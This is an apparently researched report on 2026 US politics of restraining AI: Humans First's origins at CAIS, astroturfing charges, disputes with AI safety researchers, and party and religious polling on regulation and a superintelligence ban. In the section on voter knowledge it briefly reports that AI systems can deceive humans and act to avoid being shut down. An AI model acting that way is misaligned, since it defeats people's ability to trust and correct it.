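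In January 2026 Zhang and a CAIS colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated Humans First in California. CAIS gave it an initial loan, to be repaid from donations, and also lent it people. The FLI conference page for January lists Jeremy Ornstein as working on movement strategy for CAIS, and by March he was doing the same job for Humans First. He had previously organised for the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group that opposed Trump.

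Humans First was meant to be nonpartisan, with a left-wing and a right-wing branch. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser and former Marine, ran the left-wing branch. To find someone to run the right-wing branch, members of CAIS asked Brendan Steinhauser for suggestions. Steinhauser had been an organiser in the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. He now leads the Alliance for Secure AI, which seeks support from both parties for AI safeguards and whose policy director, Riki Parikh, had worked for two Democratic senators. Steinhauser recommended Amy Kremer, whom Allen had met in December.

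Kremer had organised some of the earliest Tea Party protests and later co-founded Women for Trump. She helped organise the rally in Washington on 6 January 2021, after which some of Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol, though she took no part in the attack. She was an early promoter of the false theory that Barack Obama was born abroad, and a leading denier of the 2020 election result. Steinhauser valued her ability to bring out crowds and handle the press. Her loyalty to Trump also mattered, because Republicans would struggle to dismiss her as a Democrat in disguise.

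### From two parties to one

The group launched publicly with a tour. Spitfire News counted nine town halls in March 2026, starting with four Florida cities in the first week. Allen promoted the tour on *War Room*, where Bannon told viewers that Allen had been working behind the scenes for months. In Florida the group supported Governor DeSantis's proposed bill to require a parent's permission for children to open accounts with companion chatbots. The state senate passed it, but the speaker of the lower house refused to hold a vote, so Kremer led people to his office to demand one.

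By contrast, the audience at the New York meeting later that month seemed to lean left. Between 50 and 75 people came to a church on the Upper West Side. Allen sat in a back corner while three speakers, all with backgrounds in left-wing organising, asked politicians to refuse money from 11 "Big AI" companies and their largest investors. The list included Anthropic, which critics often describe as the company that would gain most from AI safety rules.

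Half an hour into the small meeting in a church hall, David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, shared a long article attacking Humans First with his followers on X. His post drew more than 21 million views, and Musk called the article "troubling", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

A month after the New York meeting, Humans First announced that it was now a group of grassroots conservatives seeking "an America First AI policy", with Kremer in charge. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), she said the original idea was great in theory but would never have worked, because left and right use different language and organise differently. Transformer concluded that attacks from people close to Trump had played a significant part in the change. Both explanations could be true. Conservative followers would find it hard to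 trust a group that shared an office with Kamala Harris's supporters, and Sacks had just publicised that arrangement.

Allen and McCoy, the two people most closely identified with the idea of a cross-party group, both left within months of the launch. Allen left because of the split. He still wanted nonpartisanship, though he admitted it might be "a pipe dream". McCoy left after helping to set up the left-wing branch as a separate organisation.

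Kremer hired veterans of Trump's campaigns and turned to protests against data centres. Humans First organised a national day of protest in July and announced a bus tour for September, like those Kremer had led for the Tea Party. It had also organised the May letter to Trump, in which more than 60 signatories, including Bannon, complained of "unelected elites" experimenting on the public, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. The phrase resembles "unelected tech leaders" in FLI's 2023 pause letter.

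The group's October platform moved further from its origins. Two of its demands, reported in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026), fit Bannon's nationalism but do not appear in the Pro-Human AI Declaration. CAIS had helped start a movement but no longer directed it, at least in public.

### The charge of astroturfing

Astroturfing means presenting an organised and funded campaign as a spontaneous popular movement. The conservative writer Jordan Schachtel accused Humans First of this in *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, the article in The Dossier that Sacks shared. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Its donors fund much AI safety work. Schachtel argued that effective altruists could not persuade conservatives to support regulation under their own name, so they built Humans First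 to do it for them. He said the group's website did not mention its founders' jobs at CAIS, and that its early Instagram posts showed mostly staff of allied organisations, not the "everyday people" it claimed to represent.

Schachtel also traced CAIS's funding to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz finances. By his count, Coefficient Giving had given CAIS more than $12 million. Transformer reports more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. Schachtel thought the real aim was censorship, because the same people would decide which AI answers counted as harmful, but he quoted no proposal from Humans First that would have censored anything.

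The Washington Examiner repeated the charge in May, on the day the letter to Trump came out, and cited a much larger figure from the Bull Moose Project, which campaigns for "America First" policies. The project had calculated that effective altruists spent $5.9 billion over six years. But this total covers left-of-centre political causes, grants to nonprofits and lobbying in general, and nobody has shown that more than a tiny part of it reached conservatives who oppose AI. More relevantly, the project claimed that the movement had hired about half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists or firms as "cover" while its staff and donors remained overwhelmingly Democratic.

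Other accusations were weaker. Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits, objected that Humans First used a progressive fundraising platform, but that shows little about who controls the group. Logan Dobson, of the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory, claimed, apparently wrongly, that the protesters in a Humans First photograph were AI-generated.

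Kremer replied that she had never met Moskovitz or taken his money, that he had given nothing to CAIS for several years, and that Humans First was already independent when she joined. She said she had only recently heard of effective altruism. CAIS denied that effective altruists had secretly used the organization to plant conservative activists, and said effective altruism should have less influence on AI safety. Allen said he had worked on the subject for many years and nobody could tell him what to say.

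These replies answer only part of the charge. Humans First may have been legally independent when Kremer arrived, but CAIS had incorporated it weeks earlier and had asked for names of conservatives who could lead half of it. Humans First still owed CAIS money in the summer, and Kremer would not say how much. The group did not answer when Transformer asked whether it had other funders. A populist organisation that accuses its opponents of buying influence should publish its own accounts, which would also be the easiest way to disprove the charge against it.

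When reporters asked, the organisers disclosed CAIS's role to both Spitfire News and NBC News in March, though the public would not have learned of it from the group's slogans. The accusers had interests too. Transformer identifies Schachtel as a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action and counts him among those who want faster AI development. Nathan Leamer, who compared Kremer to the man who led the storming of the Bastille, helps run the advocacy arm of the industry-funded network Leading the Future.

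Even publishers of neutral-looking reports can have such ties. The report that the Inquirer reprinted came from The Washington Post, which has a content partnership with OpenAI. The Institute for Family Studies, which has published several articles about the revolt within MAGA, endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

### Which came first, the sentiment or the money?

Several facts suggest that conservatives and ordinary protesters objected to AI before safety groups began to organise them:

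- Beck was discussing AGI on air in 2019, and Allen published *Dark Aeon* in 2023. Allen's talks with CAIS about a new group began in mid-2025.
- The audience at NatCon applauded Bannon's attack on AI developers in September 2025, four months before CAIS staff incorporated Humans First.
- Schachtel himself conceded that Bannon's and Beck's views might be genuine. He wrote that the coalition's architects "didn't build these views. They harvested them."
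- When Transformer visited a Humans First protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, it found more than 30 people who already opposed a local data centre. They included Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties, and few knew more about Humans First than its name.

Other facts suggest that money and organisation shaped what these people asked for, or how many others heard them:

- CAIS supplied Humans First with its founders, its first loan and part of its staff, and AI was a new cause for Kremer.
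- FLI organised both of the texts in which Bannon endorsed a prohibition on superintelligence, and the second repeats the first one's demand almost word for word.
- ControlAI, a British safety group, attracted just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with an established YouTube creator drew 1.6 million.
- Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public worried less about human extinction than about any other AI risk it asked about.

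Anger at technology companies, fear for jobs and religious distaste for transhumanism all predated the funding. The specific demand for a conditional ban on superintelligence came from FLI, and there is little sign that populists would have settled on it without help. "Harvested" is a hostile word, but it describes the process better than "astroturf". FLI looked for people who already agreed with it and gave them a text to sign, as unions, churches and business lobbies also do.

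The charge fitted Humans First best in March 2026, when safety staff ran the group and it presented itself as a movement of ordinary people. It fitted less well by the summer, when Trump loyalists were running the group and residents were using its protest day for their own campaign. If the Kenilworth protesters barely knew who was co-hosting their event, Humans First had not yet won them as followers. Their opposition to a local data centre also doesn't show that any of them wanted to ban superintelligence.

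### Miller's quarrel with AI safety researchers

Miller wanted to bring conservatives and AI safety researchers together, but some researchers thought his NatCon talk would divide the two groups. He posted the text, *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (Miller, 2025), on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, had already debated him there about press excerpts from the conference. Kaj Sotala, another member, made the most pointed objection in the comments on the full text. He had expected to applaud an attempt to win over conservatives, but found the talk was "demonizing anyone associated with building AI, including much of the AI safety community itself".

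Sotala meant the passage on religion, where Miller named "Rationalists" among the people who treat superintelligence as a new god. The word refers to the community around LessWrong, which includes many of the people who first warned about superintelligence. Sotala predicted that anyone persuaded by Miller would discount the opinions of the people who had done the most work on the problem.

Miller replied that regulation and treaties would not be enough without moral stigma. He thought technical safety research had no chance of slowing the companies down, and said it often served to make them look responsible. He thought many Rationalists were naive and that "bad actors" in the industry were taking advantage of them.

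Some people in the AI safety movement share part of Miller's worry. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told the Washington Post that many people in the movement risked being "too cozy with AI companies". But Miller disparaged AI safety experts while using their estimates of the chance of doom as his main evidence that the danger was real. A listener who learned to despise those experts would have less reason to believe their estimates. Miller could have condemned the companies just as harshly without also condemning their critics.

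### A coalition that blocks laws

Anton Leicht, an analyst of AI politics, thinks the alliance is better at stopping bills than at passing them. In the summer of 2026, he wrote in *The Flood* that the coalition that had defeated the state-law moratorium was "almost impossibly broad". Its members could all oppose a law that favoured the industry, he argued, but child safety groups, unions and populists would never give up state laws in exchange for federal rules on the most advanced models, even if those rules reduced the risk of catastrophe.

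Leicht's example was the first draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill, which combined federal safety duties with limits on state laws. Leicht considered the safety gains real, but the main AI safety groups rejected the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has two staff members on FLI's list for New Orleans, ran advertisements against Trahan. One showed a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht worried that politicians who cared about safety would learn not to propose compromises. He wanted donors to fund a wider range of groups, so that a pro-business Republican and a left-wing populist could each find an argument for safety that suited them.

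The Pro-Human AI Declaration does not refute him, even though many different groups agreed on its 33 principles, because the principles avoid the questions that would split those groups. The signatories did not say whether federal law should override state law, what to do about China, or which principles they would give up to get the others. Legislators usually have to choose between principles, which is harder for a coalition than endorsing a long list of them.

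Leicht conceded that the draft would probably never have passed, and that the safety groups had deliberately bet that waiting would bring a better offer. Events since then have favoured them, though Congress has still not passed a law. Trahan's November proposal, which would leave stricter state laws in place, is much closer to what the coalition wanted. The Democrats' election victory probably helped at least as much as the advertisements did.

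### Unease about Kremer

Before the Kenilworth protest, some progressives emailed a local organiser to say they were worried about marching with Humans First, which they associated with white nationalism, immigration raids and attacks on women's rights. The organiser first learned of Kremer's part in the events of January 2021 from a journalist that day. She decided that the data centre mattered more. Others may have stayed at home, but nobody counted how many.

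The reporter for Spitfire News, a progressive who attended the New York meeting, objected on more practical grounds that any federal law the alliance won would take effect under Trump, and that governors such as DeSantis would control state laws. She pointed out that nearly everyone in the church hall raised a hand when the organisers asked who was worried about mass surveillance. Yet the group supported Florida's chatbot bill, which would probably require companies to check users' ages, and such checks can require adults to upload identity documents. She also distrusted Blackburn, who had suggested that her bill on children's online safety would protect them from transgender influences.

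The objection is weaker for a ban on superintelligence. A law on what children may see gives officials wide discretion, which they can use against speech they dislike. A ban on training a certain kind of system would affect a few companies and give officials little power over speech. Progressives who distrust Kremer therefore have more reason to join her on the ban than on chatbots, although most of her supporters came to protest about chatbots and data centres.

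## What do Republican and religious voters think?

Most Republican voters are uneasy about AI and want the government to regulate it more, as do most Democrats. Pollsters know much less about whether Republicans want to ban superintelligence, because few have asked and even fewer have published the answers broken down by party. Religious voters' opinions are even harder to establish, since surveys of churchgoers mostly ask about sermons, chatbots and the future of Christianity.

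### FLI's poll of 2,000 adults

The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette conducted the poll that FLI publicised with its statement. The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The margin of error is 2.2 percentage points for the whole sample and higher for any subgroup (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025).

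Respondents read that "superhuman AI" means systems that greatly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to FLI's definition of superintelligence. They also read that many researchers think such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that supporters expect enormous benefits, and that critics warn of extreme risks. They answered after this short briefing, which most voters have not had.

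Thirty percent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Another 34% would allow it only after someone had confirmed that people could control it and make it safe, for a total of 64% opposed. Sixteen percent accepted development under current conditions, made up of 5% who wanted it as quickly as possible and 11% who were content with normal business processes. The firm classed another 16% as ambiguous, and the remaining 4% or so were presumably unsure.

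The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) treats the 5% as the only supporters of the status quo. The poll doesn't support Max Tegmark's claim, based on subtracting that 5% from the total, that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. His 95% includes people who would leave the matter to normal business processes, which is roughly what the companies are doing now, and everyone who was ambiguous or unsure. In the same poll, 59% called competition with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 19% called it a bad one. The figure that supports FLI's case is 64%, still a large majority.

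Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters a similar question a year later, at the end of September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it. The drop from 64% to 58% is not evidence that opposition fell, because the wording and the population surveyed both changed.

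### How many Republicans accept superintelligence?

Bryson Gillette described the 64% as ideologically comparable to adults overall. The 16% who accepted development leaned Republican, with 47% belonging to the party. Because this group is small, the share of Republicans who accept superintelligence is much lower than 47%.

Republicans who accept superintelligence make up 47% of 16%, or about 7.5% of all adults. To get the fraction of Republicans, divide 7.5% by the Republican share of the sample. Two other surveys suggest what that share might be:

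- The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) count 339 Republicans among 1,007 likely voters, or 34%. On that basis, about 22% of Republicans accept superintelligence.
- The Annenberg Public Policy Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, had 515 Republicans among 1,320 adults in mid-2026, or 39%, including independents who lean towards the party. That gives about 19%.

The first is probably the better guide. Bryson Gillette says the ambiguous group "skews Democratic" at 44%, but Democrats make up 49% of Annenberg's whole sample when leaners are included. Either way, roughly one in five Republicans accepts superintelligence on current terms, compared with about 13% or 14% of other adults. The accepting group has only about 320 people, so the Republican figure could plausibly range from 17% to 25%.

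Republicans are therefore somewhat more willing than other Americans to let companies proceed, but most are not. If opponents have the same party mix as adults overall, about 64% of Republicans are opposed too.

### Worry about AI

The best-designed surveys ask about AI in general. The Pew Research Center recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, so nearly every adult has a chance of being selected. In June 2025 it asked 5,023 people whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. Fifty percent of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*).

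Democratic concern had risen from 31% in 2021 to 51%, while Republican concern had fallen nine points since 2023. Bannon and Beck may have alarmed their own audiences, but by mid-2025 they had evidently not made Republicans in general more worried. Overall concern has barely changed since then, and was 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

Other polls find small differences between the parties. YouGov (2026) found that 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly. In an April 2025 poll by political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, 53% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats believed AI would threaten the future of humanity (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*).

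That level of agreement is striking, but it is weak evidence of support for any particular policy. Pew asked about AI in daily life, which does not yet include superintelligence, and people who worry about AI may be thinking of deepfakes, their jobs or their children's homework. Even a person who fears for humanity may think that a ban would fail, or that the danger is greater if China builds superintelligence first.

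### Support for regulation

Republicans are less united about regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reported in the spring of 2026 that 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. When the center asked again in June and July, the figures were 58% and 80%, a majority of each party but with a large gap of 22 points between them.

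Eichen and his colleagues found a narrower gap, with 54% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats in favour of strict regulation. They concluded that the parties were "of one mind", because party made no significant difference after they controlled for other characteristics. These included ideology, which overlaps so much with party that controlling for it would remove most of a partisan gap. The unadjusted 12-point gap is more relevant to a politician who wants to know what Republican voters think.

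Part of the disagreement is probably about who regulates AI. Anderson and Bishop reported that 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats, while Democrats were more likely than Republicans to trust the European Union. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes the change in trust in US regulation. The most likely reason for the change is Trump's return to office. Answering Annenberg's question involves judging his government, so some Republicans may have said "about right" out of loyalty.

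The gap between the parties is smaller when questions don't ask about the government's record. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research group that polls on AI, asked likely voters to choose between mandatory safety standards for the most advanced models and no regulation. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 77% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats chose standards. But the institute described the standards as preventing AI from making bioweapons or evading human control, goals that few people would oppose.

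Small changes in wording can also create a partisan gap. When the institute asked one version of a question about formal review of new models, 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats were in favour. On another version, which the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reported, 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats were in favour.

Polls of Republican voters are consistent with the 2025 revolt against the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Republicans opposed the moratorium by 50% to 31%, according to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, though the group was campaigning against it. A year later, only 20% of Republicans in an AI Policy Institute poll said they would bar states from regulating AI altogether.

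### Support for a ban

The AI Policy Institute's survey is the most useful one on a ban, because it put several versions of the idea to the same 1,007 people. Three of the results look incompatible:

- 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it.
- 63% preferred a ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation, which 17% chose.
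- 21% preferred that ban to mandatory safety standards, which 66% chose.

The first item is close to the scientific condition in FLI's statement, and 83% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats agreed with it. It comes closest to measuring Republican support for FLI's demand. But it doesn't use the word "ban" or include any alternative or drawback, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable.

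The second and third items concern a different ban, which would stop every system more powerful than those of June 2026 until research proved it safe. Most of the systems it would stop would fall well short of superintelligence, so a voter could reject this ban and still want to forbid superintelligence. Support for the ban fell 42 points between the two items, and only the alternative had changed. The institute concluded that voters were rejecting the unregulated option more than calling for prohibition, which seems right. At least 64% in each party chose standards over the ban, so no more than about a third of Republicans can have preferred the ban.

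Similarly, 57% of voters preferred banning a local data centre to allowing one with no special AI rules, but only 38% preferred a ban when the data centre came with safeguards.

Which result matters depends on what Congress offers. If it considers a serious safety bill, most voters of both parties will probably prefer that to a ban. If the only alternative to a ban is to leave the companies alone, which is close to what Congress has done so far, a ban looks much more popular.

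Two polls from September 2026 also seem to conflict. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported a survey by the progressive firm Data for Progress, in which 68% of likely voters backed a bill combining a pause on advanced AI with a ban on superintelligence. A week later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported as its headline finding that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. These findings can both be true because "stop" in the CBS poll applied to AI as a whole, whereas the bill would permanently forbid only superintelligence. Some of the 68% may also have liked the pause more than the ban.

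The table lists the questions for which pollsters have published results by party. None of them is directly about a ban on superintelligence.

| What respondents thought | Republicans | Democrats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% | 51% | Anderson and Bishop |
| AI is advancing too quickly | 66% | 71% | YouGov |
| AI will threaten the future of humanity | 53% | 60% | Eichen and colleagues |
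| The government should regulate AI strictly | 54% | 66% | Eichen and colleagues |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 58% | 80% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Mandatory standards are better than no regulation | 77% | 82% | AI Policy Institute |
| Companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it | 83% | 84% | AI Policy Institute |

### Other countries and the scientists

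A worldwide ban would need a treaty, and Republicans are wary of acting with other countries. Fox News found in May 2026 that six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently on AI regulation, while six in ten Democrats wanted it to coordinate with others. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72% of Republicans supported controls on exporting AI to adversaries, but only 49% supported coordinating safety standards with allies. These views are closer to Bannon's programme than to Sanders's. Republicans might support a ban in principle but reject the treaty that would enforce it.

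Most Republican voters still favor caution in developing AI. A Fox News poll of December 2025 asked registered voters to choose between careful development and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Balara (2025) reported that eight in ten chose care, including majorities of every group, though Republicans were among those more willing to move quickly. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported in September 2026 that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

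FLI's scientific condition could also divide the parties, because Republicans and Democrats might not be equally likely to believe scientists who said superintelligence was safe. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults, conducted in October 2025, found that AI itself was not a polarised issue, but that the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

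### Churchgoers

No pollster seems to have published figures on support for a superintelligence ban broken down by religion or church attendance. Existing surveys of believers cover other questions.

From 2 to 7 September 2025, the evangelical research firm Lifeway Research surveyed 1,200 Protestants who attend services at least once a month, with a margin of error of 3.2 points (*Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). According to Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI's impact on Christianity*, 61% were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, including 67% of those with evangelical beliefs and 55% of the rest. Of all respondents, 44% were in favour of pastors using AI to help prepare sermons and 43% were against it.

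Surveys by Barna Group, another Christian research firm, suggest that many Christians use AI despite worrying about it. Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God* reported that most of these pastors and practising Christians use AI anyway. 660 AM The Answer's *Christians Are Turning to Artificial Intelligence for Spiritual Guidance, Survey Finds* reported that 54% of practising Christians would completely or somewhat trust AI's advice on having a sense of meaning or purpose, and 62% would trust it on financial stability.

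These results suggest churchgoers take the danger of idolatry seriously, but they don't show what churchgoers want Congress to do. A Baptist who dislikes AI-written sermons may have no opinion about superintelligence. The trust in AI's advice is also a difficulty for Moore and Kim, who would need their congregations to see the next generation of the same technology as a threat.

One survey tested a religious leader's message. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed nearly 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies. They showed quotations without the speakers' names, so loyalty to a pope or a party could not affect the answers. Pope Leo's statement did best, with 60% of voters agreeing that AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment. Hawley's claim that AI works against "the working man, his liberty and his worth" won 44%, and David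 Sacks's call to cut red tape so that American companies win got 35%. But Leo's statement was about how to build AI well, so supporters of AI companies could agree with it too. The institute later endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, so it would be useful for other pollsters to repeat the survey.

### What voters know and how much they care

Bryson Gillette tested its respondents with 16 questions about what AI can already do. Among those with high scores, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those with low scores. This gap gives only limited support to Miller's claim that people who know more about AI expect worse from it, because it is partly a result of the test's design. The test rewarded people for knowing that AI can deceive humans and take steps to avoid being shut down, and someone who has heard about those behaviours also has more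 reason to object. People who called themselves experts, by contrast, were more common among those who accepted superhuman AI than in the population.

Low knowledge also makes people's answers less consistent. In the lowest-scoring group, an immediate pause was the second most popular approach, yet 39% supported unrestricted development. Respondents could support more than one approach, so some may have supported both. Annenberg's results suggest that people have real views about AI, but that many of these views are still changing. It interviewed most of its panel twice, about four months apart, and found a correlation of 0.64 between a person's two answers about AI's effect on the country, where 1 would mean perfect consistency.

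Republican voters' views can change quickly when an issue affects them directly. Between Annenberg's two surveys, Republican opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 39% to 54%. Their views on superintelligence haven't been tested in this way, because it doesn't exist yet.

AI is also not most voters' top concern, and a politician could safely ignore a view that 80% of voters hold if hardly any of them vote on it. When Toscano and Stone asked parents what worried them about their children's future, 38% chose AI's effect on job prospects, behind health (51%), crime (50%) and the quality of education (47%). The question did not mention extinction or loss of control.

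Voters also don't yet associate the issue with a party. In April 2026 Fox News found that 51% thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% Republicans, a gap within the margin of error. The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News poll in which 33% of voters called both parties inadequate on AI and another 24% saw little difference between them.

To measure whether AI policy could change votes, Toscano and Stone told each respondent that a Democratic or Republican candidate held one randomly chosen position on AI, and asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that person. Trump voters favoured candidates who would make companies liable for harm to children. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws, but those in Michigan and Louisiana strongly opposed them. Toscano and Stone warned readers to take people's reports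 of switching votes "with a grain of salt", since saying so in a survey has no consequences for them. They did not test a ban on superintelligence.

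## Is restraining AI becoming a partisan cause?

By the end of 2026, restraining AI was becoming a mostly Democratic cause among politicians but not yet among voters. That difference may not last, because voters often end up agreeing with their party's leaders.

### How an issue comes to belong to a party

Partisan coding is the process by which the public comes to see a position as belonging to one party. It usually starts with politicians, because few people have time to study a subject like AI. They rely instead on elite cues, which are signals from leaders they trust. John Zaller gave the standard account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that when leaders of both parties agree, the people who follow politics most closely agree with them, but when leaders split, those people split furthest, because they hear the messages and know which side each one comes from.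 Donors and activists then make the split harder to undo by giving money and time to candidates who take the party's line, so dissenters struggle in the next primary.

In *Party over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen showed how strong a party cue can be. He asked students to judge either a generous or a strict welfare policy and told some of them which party backed it. Liberal students favoured even the strict policy if they thought Democrats supported it, and conservatives favoured even the generous one if they thought Republicans did. The students believed they were judging the policy on its content. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope ran a similar test with Trump's name. On average, Republicans moved left when told he supported a liberal policy and right when told he supported a conservative one.

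Climate change is the best-known example of an issue that split the parties. George H. W. Bush promised in his 1988 campaign to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In the late 1990s, Gallup found that Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to think that global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with roughly four in ten Republicans. That year Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, and Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker, a pair as unlikely as Sanders and Bannon, appeared together in an advertisement calling for action on the climate. The parties kept moving apart, and Gingrich disowned the advertisement when he ran for president.

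In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of American news coverage of climate change. They found more messages from Democrats, who wanted action, than from Republican sceptics, and Republican doubt tended to grow after Democratic messages increased. They concluded that many Republicans were reacting against the other party as well as following their own.

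An experiment on Covid vaccines supports the same conclusion. In *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (2021), Sophia Pink and colleagues had unvaccinated Republicans view endorsements of the vaccines from either Republican leaders, including Trump, or Democratic leaders. Those who saw the Republican endorsements were about 7% more willing to be vaccinated than those who saw the Democratic ones. If people respond to endorsements on AI as they do on vaccines, a conservative endorsement of restraining AI should increase support among conservatives, but a prominent Democratic campaign could cancel that gain.

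The evidence on AI itself is weaker because most of it is correlational. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that Democrats in the United States and Greens in Germany were more likely than other parties' supporters to want safeguards on what AI systems produce. That matches what those parties' leaders say, but the voters may have chosen the parties because they already held such views. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, in which Republican officials were significantly less favourable than Democratic ones to government regulation of AI in general and to specific measures such as safety rules, bias audits in hiring and taxes on companies' use of robots. The parties therefore already differed before Bannon, Beck or Moore signed anything in 2025, with Republicans in local government disliking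 most of the remedies.

Toscano and Stone's survey can't measure the effect of elite cues either, because it left out the speakers' names. A researcher would have to show people the same proposal with and without Bannon's name to measure the effect of his signature.

### Three readings of the politics

Observers have read the politics of AI in three ways, and each reading predicts something different.

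The *populist* reading is that the real division is between ordinary people and elites within both parties. It predicts alliances like the one between Sanders and Bannon, disputes between each party's leaders and its voters, and elections in which a candidate's position on AI matters more than their party.

The *Democratic* reading is that restraint will become a cause of the left because a Republican White House has sided with the industry. On this reading, Democrats will campaign on AI and sponsor the strictest bills, while Republicans in office will follow Trump. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier put forward an early version of this view a year before the midterms. According to a summary by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, they said Republicans were following Trump in doubting any regulation of the industry, while Democrats talked about consumer protection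 and corporate power. In the essay, Schneier on Security's *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025), they called AI "a politicized issue" but focused more on which party would campaign on it.

The *conservative* reading is that religion and nationalism will make restraining AI a cause of the right, and that Republican legislators will sponsor bans and Republican voters will reward them for it. This seemed a real possibility in October 2025, when FLI had just announced the signatures of Bannon, Beck, Moore and Kim.

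### Bills and state laws

Republican support in Congress shrinks as AI bills become stricter. Republicans Hawley, Moran and Obernolte each wrote a safety bill with a Democrat, but Sanders and Casar's ban lists no Republican sponsor. This fits the view that a ban is a Democratic cause, but not that restraining AI in general is one.

Votes say less than bill sponsorship about whether restraining AI is becoming a partisan cause. The most famous vote, the 99–1 defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws, was too lopsided to show a difference between the parties, and Congress has passed no AI safety law since.

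In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Trahan describes a stricter version of her bill with Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act. Independent evaluators would work inside the largest AI companies, which would have to report near misses as well as serious incidents. The government could order a company to fix a particular problem or pause a model if the company had not dealt with a catastrophic risk. If Obernolte sponsored this version, that would be much better evidence of a cross-party cause than his sponsorship of the first. He wrote the first version when his party controlled Congress, and it offered the industry limits on state laws in return.

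State laws show a clearer party pattern. Trahan names three laws on the most advanced models, all from states run by Democrats: California's, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law that she says is the first to require annual independent safety audits of the leading laboratories. The laws and bills that Republicans championed in Texas and Florida were mainly about children. But California's legislators have a reason to act whatever their party, because most of the companies that build these models are there. Florida's chatbot bill also divided Republicans, which fits the populist reading.

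Party platforms offer little evidence so far. The national parties write them in presidential years, so neither party will have to take a formal position on superintelligence until 2028. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which they said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The order's rules were much milder than a ban on superintelligence.

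### Trump's cue

The clearest cue from political elites came in September 2026, when Trump called the risk a hoax and blamed it on "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". Amodei had called for a slowdown, with support from Altman, Musk and nearly 1,400 other employees of leading AI companies, according to *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026). For a few days, a cross-party response had looked possible. Nicastro reported that the Pentagon, congressional Republicans, sympathetic influencers and Palantir executives then repeated Trump's message. They gave China as the main reason to keep going and blamed effective altruists for the doubts.

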